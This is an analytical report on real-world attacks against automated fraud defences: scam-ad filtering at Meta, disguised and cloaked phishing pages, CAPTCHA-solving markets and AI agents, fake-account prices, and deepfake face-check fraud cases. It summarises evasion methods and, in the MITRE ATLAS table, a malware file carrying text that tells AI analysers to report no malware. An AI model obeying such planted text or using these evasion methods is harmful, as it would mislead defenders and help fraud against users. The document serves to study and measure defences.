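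The documents also show why a fall in user reports or visible scams can be misleading. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. People who get no response may stop reporting. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules. Scams that the rules don't cover won't appear in a count of violations, however accurate the filter is.

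Meta learned that regulators in Japan were judging it by searching its public ad library. Staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. As Stone pointed out, this also removed the ads from Meta's platforms. But the search results improved more than the platforms as a whole, so they were no longer a fair sample.

Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them and the remaining 13 million or so after a report. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026), reports from one Lithuanian organisation, Debunk.org, led to the removal of an estimated 5.9 million scam advertisements. If the two counts are comparable, Debunk.org's reports accounted for almost half of the advertisements that Meta's own checks missed and others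 reported. The total number that Meta missed is unknown, and these counts don't show how many people saw the advertisements.

If platforms checked advertisers' identities, a banned scammer could no longer simply open another account. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and might reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. When Taiwan made verification compulsory, Meta found that its systems showed the blocked advertisements more often in other countries, which moved some of the harm there. Scammers can also forge identity documents, and consultants working for Meta found that people were already using AI to do so.

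Meta aims to get 90% of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70%, according to Mobile Marketing Reads. The remaining 10% would roughly match the share of revenue Meta projected from scams and banned goods in 2024.

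## Phishing pages that got past detectors

Outsiders can collect phishing pages themselves because the pages have to be on the web to work, whereas Meta and Google decide which figures about their filters to release. Researchers have studied how criminals disguise phishing pages, whether people fall for the disguised versions, and how long browsers take to block them.

### A month of uncertain pages

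To see how criminals evade a detector in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues asked a cybersecurity company for data from a phishing detector in use. The detector used deep learning to compare a page's appearance with the websites of well-known brands. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe one such detector, at a company they call Sigma, in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* If a page closely resembles a brand's website but isn't the real one, the detector flags it as phishing. If the resemblance is weak, it treats the page as harmless. Pages in between go into a queue for staff to check.

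In July 2022 the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of them were unlike anything in the training data, and their makers may not have been trying to fool a model. The researchers looked closely at 100 of the others. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, which reproduces an entry from a public catalogue of attacks, lists the tricks they found. Phishers had changed the style of the company's name 25 times, blurred its logo 23 times and cropped it 20 times. Others had stretched the logo, replaced it or left it out. The counts total 147, so many pages probably combined several tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues say these techniques have been known for decades.

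Later papers overstate what happened when they call the 9,000 pages "evasions" or "false negatives". The model detected enough resemblance to refer the pages for human review, and according to PromptRiskDB, other parts of the company's system identified the phishing sites. Some people may still have seen such pages, since Draganovic and colleagues say that Sigma's system displayed pages that fell below its stricter threshold. But 9,000 is not the number of pages that reached victims, and calculating a success rate would also require the number of pages that the detector flagged or passed with confidence.

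### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* grew out of a research seminar held the same month, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". The 100 pages are consistent with that. A phisher who can confuse a detector by blurring a logo has little reason to calculate how each pixel affects the model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched a database of AI incidents and found no sign of attacks that used such calculations.

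They don't claim to have proved the title, however. On their conference poster, they call the question a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible, and write, "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!" One phisher might blur a logo by eye while another uses software to find the blur that the detector scores lowest, and the two logos could look the same. The researchers therefore call for forensic methods that could tell such cases apart.

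The company's queue was also a poor place to look for attacks calculated with gradients. A successful one would give the page a low score, so the detector would treat it as harmless and nobody would check it. The queue held only pages with middling scores, so it would have been full of clumsy disguises whether or not skilful ones were getting through. Although the sample is good evidence that attackers can cause trouble without gradients, it is only weak evidence that none of them use them.

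Even if attackers don't compute gradients, they could still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* points out that an attacker could make random changes and keep whichever worked best.

It is also unclear that computing gradients takes more resources than criminals have. Miao and colleagues needed only minutes per page to fool Chrome's image model, but they had a copy of it, and few phishers would have a copy of a security company's private detector. The poster quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious mark in common takes more effort than the calculation.

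The claim has since spread to other fields. elShehaby and Matrawy repeat it for network intrusion, but they cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of known cases, so their paper doesn't add an independent search.

### What a disguise costs the phisher

A phishing page has to evade the detector and then deceive a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested both steps in two studies with 470 people in the United States. Every participant knew the study was about phishing and judged 15 screenshots, seven of which showed genuine pages. In one study, the remaining eight showed ordinary phishing pages. In the other, four showed pages that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, and four showed pages from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had examined.

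| Type of phishing page | Correctly judged to be phishing |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered in the laboratory: new background | 50% |
| Altered in the laboratory: pictures added at the bottom | 53% |
| Altered in the laboratory: password shown as typed | 56% |
| Altered in the laboratory: spelling mistakes | 85% |
| Real pages that had troubled a company's detector | 63% |

Three of the four laboratory alterations made no statistically significant difference to people's judgements. Participants seldom noticed them even when they recognised the page as phishing. Only 3 of the 89 explanations analysed for pages with a new background mentioned the background. Spelling mistakes were far more noticeable.

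The real pages were significantly easier to spot than ordinary phishing. One likely reason is that they had faced a detector that looks for resemblance to a brand. The easiest way to confuse such a detector is to make the page resemble the brand less, and people may notice the difference too. The laboratory detector examined features of the page's code, so the researchers could evade it without spoiling the page's appearance.

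But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the disguise. The real pages imitated only eight of the 15 brands and dated from 2022, while the ordinary ones came from a collection published in 2018. Some phishers may also have been careless, and a badly copied logo can cause a detector to fail even if no one intended it to.

If the difference does come from the disguise, disguising a page can help it get past the detector but makes it fool fewer of its visitors. Suppose a phisher puts up 100 pages and each page that gets past the detector has 100 visitors. By the rates in the table, an ordinary page would fool 49 of its visitors and a disguised one 37. The detector that Yuan and colleagues built caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages, so two of the 100 would get through and fool 98 people. If all 100 disguised pages got through, they would fool 3,700 people, and even pages with spelling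 mistakes would fool 1,500.

If a detector caught only 20% of ordinary pages, phishers would do better without the disguise. Of 100 ordinary pages, 80 would get through and fool 3,920 people, more than the disguised pages would. A better detector therefore pushes phishers towards less convincing pages, but those pages are still convincing enough that phishers don't give up.

People who aren't expecting phishing would probably do worse than these participants. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 volunteers 20 screenshots without mentioning phishing, and asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that each showed a popular brand's webpage. Eighteen were phishing pages that Sigma's detector had not blocked outright, and these scored about 4 on average. An imitation of Instagram scored about 4.8 and a crude imitation of Netflix about 3. People with a strong interest in IT were only slightly more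 sceptical, averaging 3.98 against 4.27 for the rest.

The question was vague enough that a participant could have agreed that a page showed Netflix without believing that Netflix had made it. The researchers also picked the 18 pages from hundreds of mostly poorly made ones to cover a range of difficulty. The study shows that a few of the pages that get past a detector can fool almost anyone, but it does not show what share can.

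### How long browsers take to block a page

Chrome, Safari and Firefox check addresses against Google Safe Browsing, a blocklist of known phishing sites. A blocklist rarely blocks legitimate sites, but it can't protect people who visit a phishing page before somebody adds it to the list.

Around 2020, several studies measured how long phishing sites stay unblocked. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues ran controlled tests for a year on the blocklists used by Google, Microsoft and Opera. Tests of this kind showed that phishing sites using criminals' evasion techniques could stay unblocked for several hours on average. A related project, *PhishFarm*, found that blocklists weren't working properly in the mobile versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Protection on phones became more consistent after the researchers reported the problem.

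In another study, *Sunrise to Sunset*, the average attack lasted only 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. The security company PhishLabs reports, apparently from the same study, that sites appeared in industry blocklists nearly nine hours after the first victim's visit, and says that most of the damage was done by then. If victims arrived at a steady rate, only about 43% would have come in the first nine hours, so the claim about damage is true only if victims tend to arrive early. The study covered only phishing sites that loaded material such as logos from PayPal's own servers. Most phishing sites don't load material from the servers of the brand they imitate.

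*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader sample. Over five months, the researchers followed 286,237 phishing addresses that banks, security companies and others had reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body. Their software visited each site every half hour until the site failed to respond three times in a row. Half the sites were gone within 5.5 hours, but a minority lasted for weeks, which raised the mean lifespan to 54 hours.

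Google's blocklist included only 18.4% of these addresses and took an average of 4.5 days to add them. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 84% of the sites had gone offline before Google would have detected them. The phishers may have taken down some sites themselves after collecting enough passwords, so a short life doesn't always mean that defenders acted quickly.

Blocklists may not have become slower, even though this delay was days and the earlier tests found several hours. The two kinds of study used different sites, and a few very late additions can greatly raise an average. Lee and colleagues also counted only entries on Google's list, so their figure leaves out any warnings from the models inside Chrome.

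Google's coverage looks less poor given how few of its entries the APWG also had. Lee and colleagues collected about 10.2 million entries from Google's list during the same months, and at most 52,696 of the APWG addresses matched, about 0.5% of Google's total. Some of Google's entries may have been old or duplicated, but the APWG still seems to have missed far more of Google's sites than Google missed of the APWG's, and neither list comes close to covering all phishing.

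The 5.5 hours began when the site appeared in the APWG's data, and victims may have visited it before that. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), a study of phishing domains, gives a median detection time of 42 days for the APWG's list, and another list took a median of 64 days longer. These times appear to start at the domain's registration. A domain can sit unused for weeks before an attack, so the 42 days don't measure how long victims were exposed.

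*7 Days Later* reports that sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, compared with less than two hours for sites that hardly changed. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that changing a page helps it survive, but the difference is partly a product of their method. Their software checked each site every half hour, so it needed at least 50 hours to record 100 changes, and no short-lived site could have entered the first group. Changing a page may well help, but the comparison can't show by how much.

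### Hiding the page from the scanner

Phishers can delay detection without changing what victims see. In cloaking, a site shows a harmless page to visitors that appear to be security scanners and the phishing page to everyone else. Cloaking lets phishers show victims their best imitation of the real site, whereas a blurred logo may make victims suspicious. It also works against any model, however accurate, because the model never receives the phishing page. This is another reason phishers may not bother with calculated changes.

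Cloaking is common on phishing sites. *CrawlPhish* studied one family of cloaking techniques on 112,005 phishing websites in 2018 and 2019. *PhishParrot* (2025) cites an analysis that found cloaking code in 2,831 (97%) of 2,933 phishing kits, the ready-made packages from which criminals build their sites. The presence of the code doesn't prove that it worked, but *PhishParrot* also cites a test of 23 security scanners which found that they varied their apparent browsers and network addresses too little, so phishing sites could be programmed to recognise them. *PhishParrot* proposes using a language model to choose a browser profile for each suspicious site, so that the scanner looks more like an intended victim.

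In February 2026 the security company D3Lab examined a phishing kit containing a script called SafeBrowsingBlocker, which was meant to stop Google's warnings. According to D3Lab's *A "Safe Browsing Blocker" in a Phishing Kit* (2026), the script was largely ineffective because the browser decides whether to show a warning before any of the page's code runs. The script could also break parts of the phishing page. Buyers may never have noticed that it was failing, since a phisher who gets few passwords can't easily tell whether the browser warned people away or they recognised the scam themselves.

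### Pages made with generative AI

Language models can now write a whole phishing site from a short description, which could reduce the need for phishing kits. In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of such sites. They had 14 models imitate four brands' login pages and compared the unedited code with 64 real phishing kits.

The imitations were mostly poor. When 61 people compared a selection of them with the genuine pages, the average score was 2.02 on a scale from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"). Only 18% of the generated pages reproduced the brand's logo recognisably, compared with 42% of the kits. Of the generated pages that displayed properly, 38.7% could capture and store a password, compared with 57.8% of the kits.

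These averages understate the threat, because an attacker doesn't have to use an average model. Three of the 14 models did better than the kits, with 71% to 90% of their pages working. An attacker can also test the pages and throw away the broken ones. One of the best performers, GPT 4.1, dates from early 2025, so newer models can probably do better. The side-by-side comparison was also a stricter test than a real attack, since a victim rarely has the genuine page open next to the fake.

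Ji and colleagues made all the pages in a laboratory and did not put them online, so the study can't show how many real phishing pages come from language models or how long such pages survive. They found recurring traces in the generated code. For example, the models copied the styling of buttons well but often left out details of the text in forms. Researchers might use such traces to estimate how much phishing on the web is machine-made, at least until attackers start to remove them.

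### The pages nobody collected

Every sample of real phishing contains only pages that somebody noticed. *PhishLumos* (2025), a system that starts from one known phishing address and looks for others in the same campaign, gives some idea of how many go unnoticed. It found 77,391 addresses that were missing from the researchers' original data. At least one of 90 security engines later flagged 62,321 of them (80.5%) as malicious. A flag from a single engine is weak evidence, and some of those verdicts may have been wrong. The method also can't find a campaign unless at least one of its addresses is already known.

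Field samples are therefore better evidence that a technique is in use than that it isn't. If 100 pages contain 23 blurred logos, some phishers blur logos. But if the pages contain no calculated changes, phishers may still be making changes good enough to escape notice.

Researchers can recover some of the missing cases from messages that got past every filter and were then reported by suspicious recipients. But a page that deceives both the detector and its visitors does the most harm and is the least likely to appear in either sample.

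## What attackers pay for fake accounts, solved CAPTCHAs and undetected malware

Prices can reflect attacks that nobody noticed, unlike a sample of phishing pages. Many attackers buy what they need from specialists, and a merchant who sells fake accounts has to recover the cost of making them, including the ones the website blocked. If the website's defences improve, fake accounts there should become more expensive, even if attacks continue. The price is also part of the attacker's cost per attempt, so it affects whether an attack is profitable.

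The most useful price is the price per working item. If a merchant charges 4 cents for an account and half the accounts are dead, each working account costs 8 cents. You can't tell from an advertisement how many items work, so the best studies have also bought the goods and tested them.

### Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs

Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop programs from opening accounts or posting spam in bulk. The earliest ones showed distorted letters that most people could read but most software couldn't. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues found in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) that attackers mainly got around this by paying people to read the letters.

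The researchers sent CAPTCHAs from popular websites to eight solving services over about five months. The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand. The median answer took 14 seconds, and all but one of the services were right 86% to 89% of the time. Price was a poor guide to quality. The $20 service had a median error rate of 11.3%, while one that charged $2 had a rate of 10.3%. Some expensive services kept their customers because popular spamming programs had them built in. One service advertised a price of $1 but turned away so many requests at that price that the researchers raised their bid to $2.

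Workers' pay for solving a thousand CAPTCHAs fell from as much as $10 in 2007 to about 75 cents in 2010, as recruiters turned from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. The services became cheaper because labour did, so a website that watched only the price trend could have wrongly concluded that its puzzles had become easier. The price was still a useful measure of how much a CAPTCHA added to the cost of a fake account, which at $1 per thousand was a tenth of a cent.

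Software was less competitive. One program solved 30% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, and then reCAPTCHA changed its puzzles again. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a program with 30% accuracy that cost $10,000 to write would need over 65 million attempts to become cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand. Few programs would keep working that long. With CAPTCHAs, the defender produces new variants and the attacker has to recognise them, which is the reverse of spam and malware. The researchers concluded that careful websites had largely won the contest with software. This protected the websites much less than it otherwise would have, because attackers could hire people to solve the puzzles instead.

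### People against programs

By 2014, software could read distorted text with more than 99% accuracy. Many websites had moved on to other tasks, such as picking out the squares that contain a traffic light or sliding a puzzle piece into place. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles and compared them with the fastest attacks in earlier research:

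| Type of CAPTCHA | People: time | People: accuracy | Programs: time | Programs: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted text | 9–15 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, tick a box | 3–5 s | 71–85% | 1.4 s | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, choose images | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha, choose images | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

The programs' results come from other papers, so the people and the programs didn't face the same puzzles. The figures for distorted text also understate people's accuracy. Searles and colleagues measured accuracy by whether participants agreed with each other, and average agreement rose from 65% to 85% when they ignored capitalization. But even if people and programs were about equally accurate, the test would be bad at admitting people and stopping programs.

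Most of these programs could solve only the kind of puzzle they were built for. General AI models can attempt any kind, though at first they did so badly. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* found the best AI agents far below human level. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presented an agent that solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types without training on any of them. In June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90%, GPT-5.4 averaged 70%, and the weakest model averaged 9%. Even the best model managed only 55.5% on puzzles that required clicking icons in the right order. Scores also fell when the researchers added clutter to the page or checked how the agent had reached its answer. Stronger models have come out since, so attackers can probably do better now.

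An attacker has little reason to automate CAPTCHA solving if human workers charge less. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) reports that Teoh and colleagues' agent cost 2.4 cents per puzzle. At a 60.7% success rate, that is about $40 per thousand solved. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) reports a stable price of $1 to $4 per thousand for human solving.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb removed most of the difference by using free models that run on an ordinary laptop. Their program passed 92.6% of 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions. The models solved only about half of the individual puzzles (58% of one type and 43.5% of another), but the program can presumably try another puzzle after failing one. If it had an independent 50% chance on each of four puzzles, it would solve at least one about 94% of the time.

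*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial CAPTCHA-solving services, which beat the puzzle-based defences every time. The services' list prices ran from 10 cents to $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs, compared with $1 to $20 in 2010, so 16 years of new puzzles have not made CAPTCHAs more expensive to get past. Solving services now combine workers with software, and the fall in price could come from cheap labour, better AI or competition between sellers.

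These puzzles have burdened honest users more than attackers. If an image puzzle takes 20 seconds, a thousand of them take people more than five and a half hours, while an attacker can have a thousand solved for $5 or less. Some people also give up. In a follow-up paid study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) left before the end. Those who believed they were testing account creation were more than twice as likely to leave as those who knew the study was about CAPTCHAs. Websites may lose a smaller share of their customers, since people have less reason to finish a poorly paid study than a purchase. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of real use by more than 3,600 people, concluded that websites should stop using reCAPTCHA's second version, which relies on a tick box and image puzzles.

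### Scoring visitors in the background

Many websites have already moved to a defence that usually shows no puzzle. The third version of reCAPTCHA monitors each visitor in the background and scores the visit from 0 (probably a program) to 1 (probably a person). The website chooses the threshold. Ousat and colleagues found one of four leading CAPTCHA services on about 36,000 of the 350,000 popular sites they checked. Of those, 67% used the scoring version of reCAPTCHA and 25% used the older one. The true number is higher, because the researchers checked only landing pages and many sites protect only their sign-up or payment forms.

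The seven solving services succeeded an average of 23% of the time against background scoring. If customers also pay for failures, each success costs them more than four times the list price.

The success of AI agents that control a browser depended heavily on whether the browser had a history and an established Google account. With both in place, agents that had previously failed got through, and the defence added no measurable cost to each further attempt. The attacker therefore pays once for a trusted account instead of paying for every puzzle, and the cost of beating the defence is the price of that account. The researchers ran these tests on their own websites, however, and an attacker making millions of visits might need many accounts, since Google could notice a single account visiting so many sites.

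Background scoring saves most honest people time, but it works by collecting information about them. People who avoid being tracked may get puzzles instead. When Sivakorn and Gottlieb used new browsers with no history and no Google account, reCAPTCHA consistently gave them image puzzles. Someone who deletes cookies and stays signed out for privacy may look much the same.

### What happened when Twitter suspended the stock

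Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission (*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, 2013). The median price was 4 cents each. Merchants filled 70% of orders within a day, and their prices hardly changed.

Phone verification raised the price of fake accounts much more than email confirmation did. Purchased accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without, although part of the difference was the cost of the email address itself. Merchants advertised Facebook accounts for 10 cents each without phone verification and for 45 cents to $1.50 with it.

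Some merchants cheated by selling the same accounts more than once. Eight delivered a total of 3,317 duplicates, and one tried to sell the researchers the same thousand accounts three times. Merchants also resold about 6% of the accounts to another buyer, typically within five days. A spammer who bought one of these might have found someone else already using it, so even an account that worked on delivery could be worth less than its price.

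The researchers then used patterns in the purchased accounts, such as how merchants made up names, to find several million others. Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of all the accounts these merchants had registered. Immediately afterward, the researchers ordered 14,067 more from the ten merchants they thought had the largest stocks, and 90% were already suspended on arrival. One merchant complained that all the sellers had lost their stock. Two weeks later, 54% of a new batch of 6,879 were suspended on arrival, so the market was recovering but still far from normal.

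Throughout this, Thomas and colleagues saw no appreciable rise in prices. But at 4 cents per account, each working account cost about 40 cents when only 10% worked, and about 9 cents when 46% did. Merchants who replaced dead accounts would have absorbed some of that increase. The researchers had earlier taken stable prices as a sign that merchants faced little pressure, but list prices also stayed stable when merchants lost almost all their stock.

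One explanation is that the suspension destroyed existing accounts without making new ones much harder to create. Merchants typically kept accounts for a month before selling them, so they lost a large stock but could start again with the same methods. To keep the price up for longer, Twitter would have had to make registration itself more expensive, as the researchers recommended.

### Accounts that need a phone number

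For *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014), a team that included Google staff bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts from merchants and examined 300,000 more that Google had disabled for abuse. Phone verification is meant to make each account cost roughly as much as a phone number, but merchants had found free numbers from internet phone services, and the market price of accounts fell by 30% to 40%.

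In January, Google blocked some of these numbers and limited how many accounts others could verify. According to the researchers' slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, the price then returned to its earlier level. Merchants were still selling accounts when the team bought more in April, but the phone company that had been their easiest source of numbers accounted for only 12% of the new accounts, down from 80%.

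This is better evidence of a weakened defence than the fall in CAPTCHA prices, because Google could see from its records where the phone numbers came from, and the price recovered after Google dealt with them. The researchers describe the relationship only as a correlation, since other things could have changed at the same time. They recommend using prices as an early warning, which makes sense because a company can investigate a sudden fall without already knowing the cause.

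The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, launched in December 2025, publishes daily data on what sellers charge to receive the text message that verifies a new account on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the average price in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. Governments may therefore do more than platforms to make fake accounts expensive.

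Verification has apparently become cheaper since the Twitter study, even before adjusting for inflation. Sellers then advertised it for 10 to 15 cents in very large orders and 25 cents in smaller ones, while the index gives worldwide averages of 10 cents for X (formerly Twitter) and Instagram and 11 cents for TikTok. The comparison is rough because the earlier advertisements may have covered different countries and platforms. Jon Roozenbeek, who helped lead the Cambridge research, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

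But real costs can be higher than list prices. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. If both charged 26 cents and gave no refunds for failures, a success would cost about $1.24 from the first and at most 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference in success rates came from the type of phone number, since platforms have learned to block many virtual numbers. An index of list prices would not reflect this improvement in the defence.

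Demand affects prices too. In the month before 61 national elections, the average price rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because people running influence campaigns wanted local numbers. Prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no such link, since a fake account from one country can post about an election in another. A price rise before a vote or a fall after it therefore doesn't mean that Telegram's or WhatsApp's defences have changed.

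### Files that no scanner will flag

Security companies describe services called crypters, which repackage a malicious program so that its file no longer resembles versions that antivirus products recognize. Sellers often advertise the result as "fully undetectable". Other services check a file against many antivirus products and promise not to share it with the companies that make them. Public scanning sites do share files, so a criminal who uses one may expose the malware to antivirus companies before the attack begins.

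Private checking gives attackers something close to the free, unlimited answers that Lowd and Meek assumed in their theory. But a file that passes every scanner may still be caught when it runs, because many security products also watch what programs do.

The label "undetectable" also applies only on the day of the test. If antivirus companies used to take ten days to recognise a repackaged file and now take two, an attacker who wants to stay undetected has to buy a new one five times as often, which costs five times as much even if the list price hasn't changed. To measure this market properly, researchers would have to record how long each file stayed undetected, much as Thomas and colleagues tested whether Twitter accounts still worked.

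Buyers also have trouble judging quality. They can't check the seller's claim with a public scanner without risking exposing the file, so a disguise that doesn't work may still sell, like the ineffective warning-blocker that D3Lab found in a phishing kit. A high price for "undetectable" malware could therefore mean that detection is good and disguises are hard to make, or only that buyers can't tell which disguises work.

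## Criminal cases, incident databases and practitioner surveys

Prices show only what attackers can buy, but court cases provide some evidence of how they use it. Many of the best-documented cases concern people who faked a face or a document to pass an identity check. When money goes missing, banks and police have a reason to work out how the attacker got in, whereas a spammer who gets past a filter rarely attracts that much attention.

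### False invoices worth 500 million yuan

Prosecutors in Shanghai charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, over a fraud that had been running since 2018. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought personal details and high-definition photographs on an online black market. An app turned the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. During the tax platform's face check, the phone's camera never started, and the platform received the prepared video instead. This was an injection attack, which the official liveness tests did not cover. Passing the check allowed the group's shell company to issue false tax invoices to its clients.

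The invoices totalled 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023), a US research organisation, instead describes a similar sum as "losses of over $77 million". An entry in MITRE's database of attacks makes the stronger claim that the two people collected the money themselves.

A company that buys a false invoice can claim an expense it never had and so pay less tax. The state loses that tax and the seller earns a fee, but neither sum is the value of the invoice. Suppose the clients avoided tax worth 10% of the invoices' total value of 500 million yuan, and the group charged them 2%. The state would have lost 50 million yuan and the group would have earned 10 million. These percentages are invented, but the real sums were probably also far below 500 million yuan. The fact sheet uses the case as its example of real attacks on AI, so the error makes such attacks look much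 more lucrative than this one may have been.

### Smaller thefts from payment accounts

Two other Chinese cases involved much less money. A man in Nanjing bought personal data on 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to enter 23 accounts on a financial platform, according to the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud*. He stole 15,996 yuan, or about 695 yuan per account, and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, gathers news articles about AI incidents and labels its summaries as AI-generated, so their details may be less reliable than those in a prosecutor's statement.

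Twenty-three accounts among 1.95 million people is about one in 85,000. That isn't a success rate, because many of those people may never have used the platform and he may have tried only a few hundred accounts.

In 2026 a court in Changsha sentenced a university student to one year and ten months in prison and fined him 3,000 yuan for stealing more than 50,000 yuan over four months. The Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* describes how he and others divided the work. Some posed as customer service staff from video or gaming companies and talked victims into installing remote-control apps. The student received the victims' photographs and authentication codes, made face videos with a program he had bought, and reset the victims' payment passwords. A money-laundering group then took over and returned part of the proceeds in cryptocurrency.

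Faking the face was only one step in this scheme, and probably not the most laborious. Somebody still had to deceive each victim in conversation, and the takings of about 12,500 yuan a month had to pay everyone involved. In terms of the break-even rule, AI may have lowered the cost of the face video much more than the cost of the whole attempt.

The article also quotes experts who sensibly recommend combining face checks with other forms of authentication. But the group already needed a code as well as a face, and it obtained both.

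In April 2026, police in Ahmedabad, India, arrested four men accused of getting past both the face check and the one-time code of Aadhaar, the national identity system. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Bypass Aadhaar Security in Ahmedabad Loan Fraud* (2026) reports that they made deepfake videos with tools including Google's Gemini, changed the phone number linked to a businessman's identity, and then opened a bank account and obtained a loan. After the change, one-time codes would presumably have gone to them instead of the businessman.

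A case from Vietnam involved far more accounts. According to the OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam* (2026), a group used face-spoofing software to access and trade more than 1,000 bank accounts. If the group mainly made money by selling accounts to other criminals, we can't tell from the total how many customers lost savings. The information on both this case and the Indian one comes from early news reports, and the details could change in court.

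### A wig and a tattoo

Apart from the Shanghai case, where the profits are unknown, the largest payout went to a man who filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefit in California between October 2020 and December 2021. Applicants had to verify their identity through ID.me. He used fake driving licences that combined other people's details with photographs of himself in different wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. MITRE records that California approved dozens of the claims and paid him at least $3.4 million, several hundred times what the Changsha group stole. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

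Both the selfies and the licences showed his own face, so only the document check could have stopped him. MITRE blames flaws in ID.me's process "at the time", which implies that the company later fixed them, but MITRE's summary doesn't describe the fix. The article on the Changsha case gives advice to customers but doesn't mention any change by the bank. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether the weakness was fixed or the conviction only removed one person who was exploiting it.

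The OECD's *Convict Uses AI to Forge Identity and Evade Arrest in Istanbul* (2026) describes a man with a 19-year prison sentence who used AI to alter his photograph for a false identity document so that face checks would not recognise him. He evaded both the police and face recognition systems for an extended period. Police eventually found him because an officer noticed his wife's tattoo. If the officer had missed it, the face recognition systems' records might still have shown nothing wrong.

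### Real incidents and researchers' exercises in MITRE's database

MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a database of the methods attackers use against AI, along with case studies of particular attacks. ATLAS labels a case study an "incident" if it describes what criminals did and an "exercise" if it describes a demonstration by researchers, such as Skylight's bypass of CylancePROTECT.

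At the end of July 2026, ATLAS contained 68 case studies, of which 50 were exercises and 18 were incidents. Citing the total as a count of real attacks therefore gives a figure almost four times too high.

Even 18 is too high for recognition systems. Eleven of the incidents concern other things, such as chatbots, stolen access to language models, and malicious code hidden in AI software. Another concerns Clearview AI, a face recognition company that had misconfigured the storage of its private code. An outside researcher found the mistake, and the entry describes what a criminal could have done with the access. The remaining six are:

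| Target | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shanghai tax platform | Fraudsters replaced the camera's picture with prepared videos | False invoices worth 500 million yuan |
| ID.me and California's benefits agency | A man matched his wigs to forged licences | At least $3.4 million paid out |
| Phishing detector | Phishers altered brand logos by hand | One model missed the pages, but other parts of the system caught them |
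| Customer identity checks | Criminals sold a tool for making deepfake selfies and false documents | The entry explains how buyers could use it |
| AI malware analysers | A malware author included text telling AI tools to report no malware | The text didn't work on the models researchers tried |
| VirusTotal, a malware-sharing site | Somebody uploaded many variants of one ransomware program | Possible poisoning of detectors' training data |

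MITRE records a successful fraud in only two of the six entries, and none of the summaries mentions gradients. The phishing entry is based on the study by Apruzzese and colleagues that examined 100 pages from a company's detector, so it isn't separate support for their view that attackers prefer simple methods.

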